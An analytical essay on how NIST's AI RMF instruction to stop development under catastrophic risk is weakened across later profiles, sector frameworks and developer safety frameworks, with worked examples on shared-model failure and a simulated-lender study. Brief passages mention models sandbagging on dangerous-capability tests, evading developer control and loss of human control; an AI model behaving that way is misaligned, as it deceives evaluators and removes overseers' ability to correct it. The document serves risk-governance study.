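The AI RMF's instruction on catastrophic risk is one sentence long. NIST says that when an AI system presents an unacceptable level of risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk sufficiently. Risk is unacceptable, for example, when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present". NIST sets no threshold for "catastrophic", but the word usually refers to harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or loss of human control over AI.

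The sentence is easy to lose because it appears in an introductory passage on setting priorities, and none of the 72 subcategories repeats it. The closest is MANAGE 1.1, under which an organisation decides whether development or deployment should proceed. A profile writer could adapt all 72 subcategories faithfully without addressing the instruction to stop. Checking the profile against a crosswalk of the subcategories wouldn't reveal the omission, because the crosswalk would have no row for it.

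NIST also reworded the sentence before publishing it. UC Berkeley quoted the earlier version in comments on the second draft and urged NIST to keep it. That version began "In some cases", which left room to continue in others, so dropping "some" made the sentence stronger. The draft referred to systems with "the highest risk", while version 1.0 refers to unacceptable risk. The later wording is more sensible because every company has a highest-risk system, even if that system poses little risk.

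The last change weakened the sentence. In the draft, work could resume once the risk was "sufficiently mitigated", but in version 1.0 it can resume once the risk is "sufficiently managed". Under MANAGE 1.3, an organisation can respond to a risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. A company might therefore argue that it had managed a catastrophic risk by buying insurance. The word "sufficiently" counts against that reading but doesn't rule it out, as the draft's wording did.

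### Following the sentence into later documents

Suppose the electricity company's storm-switching system runs on a general-purpose model that many other utilities also use. Researchers discover that a forged weather bulletin could make the model recommend disconnecting lines in a dozen states at once. Nobody has tried it yet. The AI RMF calls on the company to stop using the system, safely, until the risk is under control. Later documents differ on when to act and what to do:

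| Document | When to act | What to do | What happened to the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | The risk is unacceptable, for example because catastrophic risks are present | Stop development and deployment safely | Original |
| Playbook, suggestions for MANAGE | The risk exceeds the organisation's own tolerance | Decommission the system | Weakened |
| Generative AI profile, suggestions for GOVERN 1.3 | The risk is unacceptable, for example because "large-scale risks could occur" | Re-evaluate risk tolerances and plan how to halt | Wider trigger, weaker action |
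| Financial-services framework | Depends on the control objectives | Have mechanisms for shutting systems down | Means of stopping kept, duty to stop not settled by that |
| Critical-infrastructure concept note | The system is under strain or has failed | Degrade gracefully or fail safely | Replaced, so far |

NIST's *Manage*, the part of the Playbook that covers the MANAGE function, makes five suggestions for MANAGE 1.1. They involve considering, tracking and evaluating risks and benefits, but none involves stopping if the risks are too high. The instruction to decommission systems that exceed an organisation's risk tolerances comes later, under MANAGE 2.3, 3.1 and 4.1. It is firm, but it depends on a tolerance the company sets for itself. If the electricity company's tolerance covers only power cuts in its own service area, a threat to a dozen states might not exceed it.

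The Playbook improves on the AI RMF in one respect. The AI RMF recommends a safe stop without explaining how to achieve one, while the Playbook suggests backup systems and protocols that limit the disruption. The Playbook also lists a 2022 paper by Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues that gives guidance on catastrophic AI risks, written while NIST was still drafting the framework. However, the paper is in a long reading list under MANAGE 2.2, which is about sustaining the value of deployed systems, so a reader worried about catastrophe might not look there.

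NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), stays closest to the original wording. It shares its main title with the AI RMF but is numbered AI 600-1. Under GOVERN 1.3, it repeats the first two examples of unacceptable risk and changes the third from catastrophic risks that "are present" to large-scale risks that "could occur". This trigger covers more cases, so no meaning is lost there. Meaning is lost in the action, because an organisation should now take such risks into account in its tolerances and devise a plan to halt, and it can do both without halting anything. In the case of the forged bulletin, the electricity company could write its plan and leave the system running.

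NIST states that the AI RMF's own actions already apply to generative AI, so a company that follows both documents should still halt. But some readers will use only the profile, and the Texas law that protects firms for following a framework names the profile. A court could find that a firm had substantially complied with the profile even though the firm had only planned to halt.

The financial-services framework keeps NIST's subcategories, and American Banker reports that it includes mechanisms for shutting AI systems down. Neither fact shows whether the framework tells banks to use those mechanisms because of a catastrophic risk. The instruction to stop isn't in a NIST subcategory, so the framework includes it only if it was added to the 230 control objectives or the accompanying guidance. A reader has to search those texts to find out, because a summary can easily leave out one sentence.

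Sheh and Stanley's concept note for critical infrastructure doesn't use the word "catastrophic" or mention ceasing development or deployment. It does emphasise robustness against attackers, which would make the forged bulletin less likely to work, but it doesn't say what an operator should do after learning that a system isn't robust. Graceful degradation and fail-safe operation take effect once something has gone wrong, so a system could satisfy both requirements and keep running until the bulletin arrived. NIST can still fix this by copying one sentence into the profile.

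### What the generative AI profile covers

Some catastrophic risks survive in the generative AI profile. The first of its 12 risks is that AI could make it easier to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. NIST suggests that developers write a test plan for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities before they develop highly capable models. It also suggests that organisations involve national security professionals where a system may raise such risks, and regularly check whether people can get around the system's safety measures.

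Loss of human control over AI isn't among the profile's 12 risks. NIST explains that the profile focuses on risks with existing empirical evidence and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This is reasonable in one respect, because a company with a long list of hypothetical dangers may neglect the ones its customers face every day. But waiting for evidence of harm makes sense when the first accident is small enough to learn from, and it works badly for catastrophes because some might be too severe for that.

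The rule also ties the profile to what people knew in July 2024. NIST cited research that found language models gave would-be biological attackers little help beyond what a search engine provided. Models have improved a great deal since then, and NIST recommended continuing to assess the risk. A company that copied the 2024 finding into its risk register without reassessing the risk would be relying on tests of models that are no longer advanced.

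NIST suggests a similar condition for whistleblowers, protecting employees who report a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. An engineer who noticed a model behaving strangely during a test, but couldn't yet explain or reproduce the behaviour, might not qualify, even though early warnings of an unfamiliar danger are likely to look like this.

### A profile written to keep these risks in

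Researchers at UC Berkeley led a profile with a different starting point. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, wrote mainly for developers of the largest models, and one of their stated aims is to prevent catastrophic events. They mark certain steps as high priority and treat them as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile. Two of these steps fall under subcategories for which NIST's generative AI profile has no suggested actions:

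| Subcategory | NIST's generative AI profile | Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5: determine risk tolerances | No actions | Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks |
| MAP 5.1: identify the likelihood and size of impacts | Six actions, including two on where content came from | Identify whether the model could have catastrophic impacts |
| MANAGE 1.1: decide whether to proceed | No actions | Check every high-priority step before each major stage or investment |

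The Berkeley profile quotes in full NIST's instruction to cease development, as an example of a threshold under MAP 1.5. People who work through the framework by subcategory number will therefore find it. The placement also connects the instruction to MANAGE 1.1, because a developer must check its thresholds before deciding to proceed. But the instruction doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before development stops. Two developers could adopt it word for word, and one might stop at a one-in-a-million chance while the other continued at one in a thousand.

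Under MAP 5.1, Barrett and colleagues list several ways a model could cause catastrophic harm, including misuse for weapons, the ability to deceive people, loss of control, and correlated failures across many important uses. The forged weather bulletin is a correlated failure, since the same trick works on every utility that relies on the model.

Version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile, from January 2025, incorporates actions from NIST's generative AI profile and expands on risks that the NIST profile leaves out. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that trusted the result would conclude that the model was below its threshold. The Berkeley profile leaves AI agents to a future version.

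The Berkeley profile also states that it does not provide full guidance for applications in particular sectors. This is reasonable for a document addressed to developers, but it means an electricity profile can't cover catastrophic risk just by citing the Berkeley profile.

### "Systemic risk" means different things

Writers who look for catastrophic risk in other documents will often find the phrase "systemic risk" instead. They shouldn't assume that two documents mean the same thing by it:

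| Field or text | What "systemic risk" refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy | Many banks stop lending in the same week |
| Cybersecurity | One failure whose effects keep spreading | A faulty update to widely used software stops hospitals and airports |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models | A model helps someone make a biological weapon |
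| A footnote in NIST's generative AI profile | Harm to society or to an "ecosystem" | Data privacy, environmental damage and intellectual property |

The financial definition of systemic risk comes from a 2009 report to the G20 by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in much the same way for computer networks. In both fields, the risk comes from connections between organisations, and the first failure may be ordinary.

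The EU AI Act instead ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities. Suppose 500 banks rent a simple credit-scoring model from one vendor, and a fault makes it reject every applicant. That could be a systemic risk in finance, but the Act wouldn't count it as one because the model isn't general-purpose. A powerful chatbot that helped one person make a pathogen would pose a systemic risk under the Act but not in finance, because the pathogen could kill thousands without disturbing the payment system.

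A crosswalk that treated the two definitions as equivalent would therefore assign the wrong tests. The bank would test its chatbot for dangerous biological knowledge when its supervisor wanted to know how many other banks used the same vendor. NIST's footnote could cause even more confusion because it classifies CBRN as a misuse risk. Someone searching the generative AI profile for "systemic risks" would find intellectual property but could miss CBRN weapons.

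### Whether sector profiles can leave it to developers

A sector association might argue that catastrophic risk isn't its job. Developers can test a model before release, while a water utility never sees the training data. Having 16 sectors examine the same model would waste effort and give utilities a duty they can't perform. This argument is right for some risks. A power company can't find out whether its vendor's model could help someone make a pathogen, and it shouldn't claim that it can.

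Developers also have rules of their own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe two sets:

- The EU AI Act has obligations for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, and those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing the risk.
- California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as one.

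A third set is voluntary. Reuters reports that six companies have agreed under the White House accord of September to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, readers can't learn from a sector profile what the accord covers.

The association's argument fails if the rules for developers leave out a risk that matters to the sector, and SB 53 leaves one out. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A model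 that gave every utility bad advice in a storm could kill hundreds of people without doing any of these. That would meet the harm threshold, but the developer's framework wouldn't have to cover the risk.

### How well developers' frameworks do

The argument also depends on the quality of the frameworks that developers write. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored those of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. An imaginary company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the 12 would have scored 54 percent:

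| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and companies typically described open research questions instead of measures they would take. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. So the instruction to cease seems to weaken in developers' documents much as it does in the profiles. An electricity association that left the duty to stop to its vendor might be relying on a company that has promised only to consider stopping.

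Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. If each one treats a danger as acceptable because its rivals' models are just as dangerous, they can all lower their standards together without breaking a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

The study assessed what companies had written, not what they did, so a score of 18 percent doesn't measure how safe a company is. A company might have excellent unpublished procedures, or ignore good published ones. SaferAI did the scoring with criteria based on its own model of risk management, and another assessor might weigh them differently. Companies also revise their frameworks, so scores from 2025 may not describe the documents now in force.

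Even a perfect framework might not help the electricity company once a model has failed. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that developers' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect coordinated responses when prevention fails. Developers neglect this preparation because they would pay for it themselves, while the benefits would be spread among everyone else. Mengesha proposes shared protocols and standing groups like those for nuclear accidents and pandemics. A developer can't set these up alone, because it doesn't run the power lines or the hospitals.

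The Berkeley profile has a better rule for dividing the work. Under GOVERN 2.1, an organisation takes responsibility for a task if it has the information and capability to do it, or has substantially more of either than others in the supply chain. The developer would then test for dangerous knowledge of biology, and the utility would make sure it could run the grid without the model. If nobody could see how many sectors depended on the same model, the task of tracking this would need a new owner.

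### Sixteen sectors and one model

Dependence on a shared model can create a catastrophic risk that no sector's own profile shows. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors accepts a 0.5 percent chance of a severe AI failure each year. A sector could reasonably consider that low, since it means an average of one failure every 200 years.

If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more sectors fail in the same year is

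1 − 0.995¹⁶ − 16 × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁵ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 percent. The second term is the chance that no sector fails, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. Now suppose that all 16 rely on one model, and a fault in that model causes every failure. Each sector's risk is still 0.5 percent, but whenever one fails, they all do. The middle column below is a compromise, in which a shared fault accounts for about a fifth of each sector's risk:

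| In a given year | Independent failures | One-fifth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sector fails | 92.3% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Exactly one fails | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Two or more fail | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| All 16 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Average number of failures | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The average number of failures is the same in every column, so an auditor looking at one sector at a time would find no difference. With a fully shared model, most years would even look safer, but the country would have about a 5 percent chance of losing all 16 sectors at once over a decade. Even a little sharing, as in the middle column, raises the chance that all 16 fail from practically zero to one in a thousand, while hardly changing the chance that two or more fail.

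Losing 16 sectors together is also likely to be much worse than losing them one at a time. When a storm damages one utility, others can lend it crews, and hospitals can run generators on fuel delivered by truck. None of this works if transport, fuel, payments and communications have failed too. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of sectors that fail, so that two simultaneous failures are four times as bad as one. The expected harm is then 0.086 units a year if failures are independent and 1.28 if they are fully shared, about 15 times as much.

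The fully shared case is an extreme. Sectors use a variety of models, many systems can run without a model, and a fault that ruins a model's medical advice might not affect its advice on power lines. The question is how far real infrastructure is from the left-hand column.

In their December 2026 paper for Carnegie, Pendleton and colleagues describe AI investment concentrated in a handful of companies, on top of an earlier concentration in cloud computing that has already led to several large outages. They also note that the grid increasingly relies on AI, while AI relies on data centres that need power and water. A failure could therefore feed back to its source, for example if a bad recommendation from an AI model cut power to the data centre that runs it.

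This is evidence that suppliers are concentrated, but it doesn't show what share of operators would fail with any particular model, which we must know for the calculation. Brand names won't reveal that share either. NIST observes that foundation models are so difficult to train that developers reuse a limited number of them, so a bank and a water company could buy different products from different vendors and still depend on the same model.

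NIST's generative AI profile already suggests how to collect the missing data. Under GOVERN 1.6, organisations should consider recording in their inventories which foundation model, and which version of it, underlies each system. One company's inventory can't show how many critical systems share a model, but somebody could count them if firms reported these entries to their sector bodies and the 16 bodies compared them.

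The same profile warns about shared failure, but does so in its material on bias. NIST describes "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on one algorithm and so become prone to failing together, and calls foundation models potential single points of failure. It discusses single points of failure under "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", which it links to fairness, validity and reliability, but not to safety or resilience. It also suggests that organisations consider special risk levels for monoculture, but labels that suggestion only as a bias risk. An electricity company that filtered the profile for safety risks could miss the warning, and NIST could remove it by accident if it shortens the material on bias in a revision.

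Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to monitor these connections. ARI (2026) argues for making AI its own critical infrastructure sector and maps its interdependencies with the others. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group wants CISA to lead on the sector's cybersecurity, and designation would unlock federal resources. A seventeenth sector would at least have an agency with a reason to ask who depends on whom. But if the sector's profile covered only attacks on AI companies, still no one would be responsible for ordinary faults in a shared model.

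### What an operator can do about a remote risk

Operators may object that they can't do anything useful about risks this remote. A water company with twelve employees can't estimate the chance that a frontier model will escape human control, when even the federal assessments that GAO audited mostly gave no likelihoods. A control on catastrophic risk might produce only a paragraph that companies copy from one another, and it could take time away from fixing leaks and billing errors. NIST warns in the AI RMF that unrealistic expectations about risk can waste scarce resources.

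The objection is sound if the profile asks operators to predict catastrophes. But the water company can prepare to work without a model even if it doesn't know why the model might fail. The same preparation helps whether the cause is a cyberattack, a bad update, a vendor's bankruptcy or something nobody has thought of. Under GOVERN 6.2, NIST already suggests identifying and testing fallbacks, which can include manual processing.

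Suppose each of the 16 sectors has a manual fallback that works nine times out of ten, and the fallbacks fail independently. When the shared model breaks down, an average of 1.6 sectors fail instead of 16, and the chance of losing all of them is again practically zero. The fallbacks have to be independent because if all 16 sectors switch to the same second model, and it is unavailable one time in ten, they still fail together in 0.05 percent of years.

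People forget how to run a system by hand, so a company that wants to keep that ability has to pay for practice it may never need. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace some of the workers who could step in, which would leave fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They argue for adding protections now, before doing so becomes too expensive. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

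Preparation may pay for itself at some companies. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as a competitive advantage, because companies benefit over time from AI's gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A bank that can still make payments when its rivals can't will probably win customers. But the advantage is smaller for a water company with no rivals, and even the bank doesn't profit from preventing wider harm. Commercial incentives alone will therefore produce too few fallbacks, which is a good reason for a profile to require them.

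A fallback also helps only if someone knows when to use it. If a model stops working, every operator will notice. If it gives slightly bad advice to everyone, each company may see a few odd recommendations and blame the weather. The pattern appears only when somebody compares reports from many companies. An electricity profile could deal with both problems, and restore the AI RMF's instruction to stop, with a control like this:

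> If the company learns of a fault that could make this AI system fail at several companies at once, the control-room manager reports it to the sector's coordinating body the same day. The manager stops using the system for switching decisions within [time set by the company, at most 24 hours] and uses the manual fallback. The system returns to use only after someone outside the operating team confirms that the fault is fixed.

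In the case of the forged bulletin, the company would have to act before any harm occurred, whatever its own risk tolerance. If forty utilities disconnected the same system during the same storm, the sudden change could cause blackouts, so the coordinating body might need to stagger the shutdowns. NIST's original sentence allows for this, because under it development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner".

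The control does nothing about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and an electricity company couldn't do much about that anyway. The profile should state that it leaves such risks to developers and name the rules that apply to those developers. Readers could then check whether the rules cover the risk. SB 53, for example, covers biological weapons but not bad advice in a storm.

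## Testing whether a profile kept its meaning

The control for shared faults works only if a manager hears about the fault, realises that it could affect several companies, and has the power to stop using the system. Comparing the control with NIST's sentence word by word won't show a reviewer whether any of that would happen. To find out, someone has to give people the text and a difficult situation, then see what they do.

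Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tried this with the AI RMF itself, but used a language model to simulate the people. An institute backed by NIST and the National Science Foundation supported their work.

### The AI RMF in a simulated lender

They instructed GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to play one of four people at a consumer lender: an executive for the whole enterprise, an executive for one line of business, a middle manager, or the system owner, who works closest to the AI. Each role dealt with both a conventional machine-learning model that scores the risk of lending to an applicant and a copilot, a language-model assistant that helps underwriters assess loan applications.

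Each role also faced three hard cases:

- a borderline refusal with a weak justification,
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, with no clear source and nobody clearly accountable, and
- underwriters who rely on the system too much and have drifted away from the intended way of working.

That makes 24 combinations, and GPT-5.5 answered each five times, for 120 responses. It had the AI RMF as source material and had to explain what it would do under the framework, who had authority, how its response related to the risk, and where the limits were.

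A language model then scored each response separately against a fixed rubric, with instructions not to reward polish, length or paperwork for its own sake. The rubric separates local activity, governance value and risk reduction, which are easy to confuse. If a system owner sets up a monthly report on the copilot's errors, that is local activity. The report has governance value if it helps the organisation see a problem, decide what to do and correct it, for example by reaching an executive who restricts the copilot and has the underwriters told. It counts as risk reduction only if there is a specific reason to think that the restriction makes wrongful refusals rarer or less harmful.

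All 120 responses turned the framework into sensible local activity. Only 57 earned full marks for governance value, and 22 of those 57 also earned full marks for plausibly reducing risk. The results for governance value depended heavily on the role:

| Role | Strong connection to authority | Governance value |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
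| Middle manager | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The type of system made little difference to governance value but a large difference to risk reduction:

| System and hard case | Responses | Framework fully fits the system | Governance value | Reduced risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, weak refusal | 20 | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Scoring model, disparity | 20 | 20 | 13 | 8 |
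| Scoring model, drift | 20 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Scoring model, all cases | 60 | 60 | 27 | 17 |
| Copilot, weak refusal | 20 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Copilot, disparity | 20 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Copilot, drift | 20 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Copilot, all cases | 60 | 33 | 30 | 5 |

Simons and Broniatowski explain these results with two conditions, one of which is that the framework has to fit the system-in-use. A scoring model has thresholds, error rates and overrides that a lender can measure and adjust. A copilot affects which facts an underwriter notices and how the underwriter writes up the reasons for a decision. A lender could find the copilot's answers accurate in tests and not know that its underwriters had stopped reading applications. To get the top score for fit, the system must have a stable purpose and be used for that purpose, and the organisation must be able to see and correct the risk from within the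 boundary it governs.

The other condition is a connection to authority. Somebody has to turn local work into information that people at other levels can use, that information has to reach someone who can change something, and that person's decision has to get back to the staff who carry it out. A warning must include answers to the authors' questions, "so what, and now what?" The rubric uses the lowest score among the parts of this chain, so excellent monitoring can't make up for having no one to act on its findings.

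Every response that earned full marks for reducing risk met both conditions. But 16 of the 38 responses that met both conditions missed full marks because they gave no convincing mechanism for reducing harm.

In the copilot drift case, 16 of 20 responses had full marks for fit, but none reduced risk. The simulated staff could see that underwriters were relying on the copilot too much but had no good way to stop them. The disparity case produced the most governance value, probably because everyone from the system owner to the chief executive understands a possible discrimination lawsuit. Gradual drift is less likely to attract an executive's attention on its own, so a profile needs an explicit trigger for it.

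### What the simulation can and can't establish

The authors acknowledge that they studied simulated roles rather than real teams, covered a single industry, and used a scoring method that nobody has validated. A language model wrote the answers and a language model scored them, so the scores would not reveal an error about how lenders work if both made the same mistake.

The gap between executives and system owners is also partly built into the roles. An enterprise executive can pause a system, so a response from that role needs little escalation to reach someone with authority. Simons and Broniatowski rightly say that the gap is evidence of where organisations put authority, not of better reasoning by executives. But a gap as wide as 30 to 3 may reflect how GPT-5.5 portrays a lender as much as how real lenders work.

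The score for moving work through the organisation, the judgement of governance value and a separate judgement of "visible value" also gave identical counts for every role. The paper treats the three as related signs of one thing, so the claim that governance value requires a connection to authority is closer to a definition than a discovery. The result on fit is more informative. None of the 19 copilot responses that had governance value without full fit reduced risk, compared with 5 of the 11 that had both.

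Simons and Broniatowski call their test conservative because the simulated staff knew unusually well who did what in the company. Real staff would probably be more confused. But real organisations could also do better than the simulation in some ways, because a system owner might know an executive personally or refuse to turn the copilot back on.

Finally, every prompt included the AI RMF, so we have no responses written without it for comparison. Because GPT-5.5's training already covered a lot about lending and risk management, we can't tell how much the framework contributed to the perfect score for local activity.

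The study is still useful for deciding where to look for problems. It suggests that reviewers should spend less time asking whether staff understand a profile and more time asking what happens after they act on it. The authors recommend that NIST's guidance link each activity to the decision it improves, the signal it produces, the person who interprets that signal, the authority needed and the available corrections. A profile writer could add these as columns. For the copilot, an entry might look like this (the details are invented):

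| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Monitor how underwriters use the copilot |
| Decision | Whether to restrict it |
| Signal | The share of written reasons that underwriters copy from it unchanged |
| Who interprets the signal | The lending manager |
| Who can act | The head of consumer lending |
| Possible corrections | Limit the copilot to checking documents, or hide its draft until the underwriter has written one |

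An empty cell under "who can act" would warn the writer before the profile came into use.

### What organisations do with the framework

Studies of real organisations could be used to check the simulation, but few cover the AI RMF specifically. Simons and Broniatowski cite Kolo (2025) for a gap between awareness of the framework and adoption. The subtitle of Kolo's article refers to "RMF adoption in mid-sized enterprises", but RMF is also the usual abbreviation for NIST's older Risk Management Framework, which covers the security of information systems. The citation alone therefore doesn't establish that Kolo studied AI.

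According to IANS's survey of 113 chief information security officers, *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), 61 percent of their organisations are aligning with the AI RMF. About 71 percent have done no adversarial testing of their AI systems, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, and 37 percent say such testing isn't currently a priority.

These groups must overlap. Even if every organisation that has done such testing is also aligning with the AI RMF, they account for only 29 of the 61 percentage points. The remaining organisations, which make up 32 points and more than half of those that say they are aligning, have done none. Under MEASURE 2.7, organisations should evaluate the security and resilience of their AI systems. They could do this in other ways, and some may have only just started. But an organisation can evidently describe itself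 as aligning before it has tested how its AI responds to an attacker. Similarly, IANS found that 60 percent keep a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 23 percent periodically audit or recertify their AI inventory.

Confidence is a poor substitute for these details. In a survey of more than 500 US business leaders for Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), 74 percent said their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today, while 27 percent called their AI governance programme fully mature. Schellman sells such audits and benefits if companies worry about the difference. The two answers are compatible, since a company can meet an audit's requirements with a programme that still needs work. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) found that 77 percent of organisations were working on AI governance, but that figure covers everything from a first meeting to a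 full programme.

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) proposes a maturity model, based on the AI RMF, for rating how well companies apply the framework rather than just whether they use it. The paper warns that evaluators who treat the model as a checklist could give false assurance of compliance, so it requires them to explain their ratings and provide evidence.

Studies of what staff do are more detailed, though mostly about responsible AI in general. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build and manage AI. They cite two that report practitioners adapting frameworks such as the AI RMF and building them into their organisations' work. They also found progress since 2019. Early studies described engineers discovering bias by accident, while many recent ones describe established procedures for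 fairness testing.

But more than 120 of the 161 studies found that people responsible for this work often lacked the necessary expertise. Many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to explain governance goals in a form that engineers could implement. GPT-5.5 had a related difficulty, since only 63 of the 120 simulated responses earned full marks for making the work useful to another level of the organisation. However, all 120 earned full marks for turning the framework into work for the assigned role, and real staff without the expertise may be unable to do even that. The simulation therefore probably leaves out an obstacle that matters in real companies, and a profile that a language model can use may still be unusable for the people it is meant for.

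A weakness of this literature is that it relies on what people tell researchers. Deng and colleagues count 106 studies with interviews and only two with controlled experiments. People may describe a procedure more favourably than an outside observer would after watching it for a week.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a study of one technology organisation in 2023. Researchers sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project team meetings and four working sessions, and interviewed five people. They had hoped to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but concluded that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt little connection to these tools and resisted using them. The researchers caution against generalising from a single organisation. Still, a profile can preserve every requirement in the AI RMF and change nothing if data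 scientists never open it. Comparing the texts would not detect this problem, because no meaning has been lost.

### Reconstructing the principle from the controls

Two ways to test a profile, deciding hard cases and tracing authority, build on Simons and Broniatowski's study, although they tested only the framework and never compared it with a profile. Back-translation comes from the translation of questionnaires. Double mapping, in which two people classify the same material independently, comes from fields such as medicine. These last two methods are applied to AI profiles by analogy, so it makes sense to try them on a few subcategories first. The working times below are rough guesses for planning.

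In back-translation, one translator puts a questionnaire into French, say, and another who has not seen the original puts it back into English. Differences between the two English versions show where meaning may have changed. For a profile, the reviewer gives the controls to someone who has not seen the AI RMF and asks what principle they serve and when the company would have to act. The reconstructions in this table are invented, but the controls appeared earlier:

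| What the reader sees | What the reader might write | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A quarterly disconnection drill and a log of the times | Operators can switch to manual control quickly | Noticing that the system is misbehaving |
| The five controls that SCF links to GOVERN 1.7 | The company disposes of old equipment and software securely | Retiring an AI system without creating new risks, such as operators who have forgotten how to work by hand |
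| A signed register of AI laws, updated each January | The bank knows which laws apply to its AI | Obeying them |

This test is good at detecting omission and proxies, because the reader can't reconstruct a requirement that left no trace in the controls. It can also reveal narrowing, if the reader writes "staff" where NIST meant everyone. It is less good at detecting duties assigned to the wrong party. A reader would translate "The company shall verify the training data" back into a sound principle, even if the company will never see the data.

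The reader must see only the controls. The financial sector's framework prints NIST's wording directly above its own, which helps a bank but would reveal the answer in this test. A profile that only repeats "AI systems should be safe" would also pass, without specifying what anyone should do.

Knowledge of the AI RMF causes the same problem. A specialist who sees the word "disconnect" may fill in the rest from memory of MANAGE 2.4. Current language models are poor readers because the framework was almost certainly in their training data. The reviewer can reduce the problem by asking the reader to point to a control that supports each part of the reconstruction.

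At 20 minutes for each subcategory, one reader would need 24 hours to cover all 72. A second reader doubles that time but helps show whether a requirement is missing from the answers because of the profile or because the first reader overlooked it. The reviewer must then compare the answers with the source, which takes about as long again. A small association could start with the outcomes on safety and shutting systems down.

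### Asking two people to make the same mapping

Double mapping tests the crosswalk. Two people decide independently which controls match which outcomes, and the reviewer measures how often they agree. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two people who marked almost everything as related would agree most of the time even if they never read the texts. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

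kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than we would expect by chance. Suppose two mappers judge 100 pairs, agree on 80 of them, and each marks 70 as related:

| | Second mapper: related | Second mapper: unrelated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mapper: related | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First mapper: unrelated | 10 | 20 | 30 |
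| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If they had each marked 70 percent of the pairs as related at random, they would both have chosen "related" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of pairs and "unrelated" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

So the mappers achieved only about half of the possible improvement on chance, which is less impressive than "80 percent agreement" sounds.

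Kappa can be much lower with the same 80 percent agreement. If each mapper marked 90 of the 100 pairs as related and they agreed on 80 pairs, every agreement would be on a related pair and none on a gap. Chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. This matters for crosswalks like SCF's, which has a match for every outcome, because readers most need to know where there is no match.

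The choice of pairs also affects the result. Comparing 72 subcategories with the 230 control objectives in the financial sector's framework gives 16,560 possible pairs, most of them obviously unrelated. Two mappers could agree on 98 of 100 random pairs without making a difficult decision. The reviewer should instead choose pairs that somebody might reasonably match, and publish the whole table with kappa.

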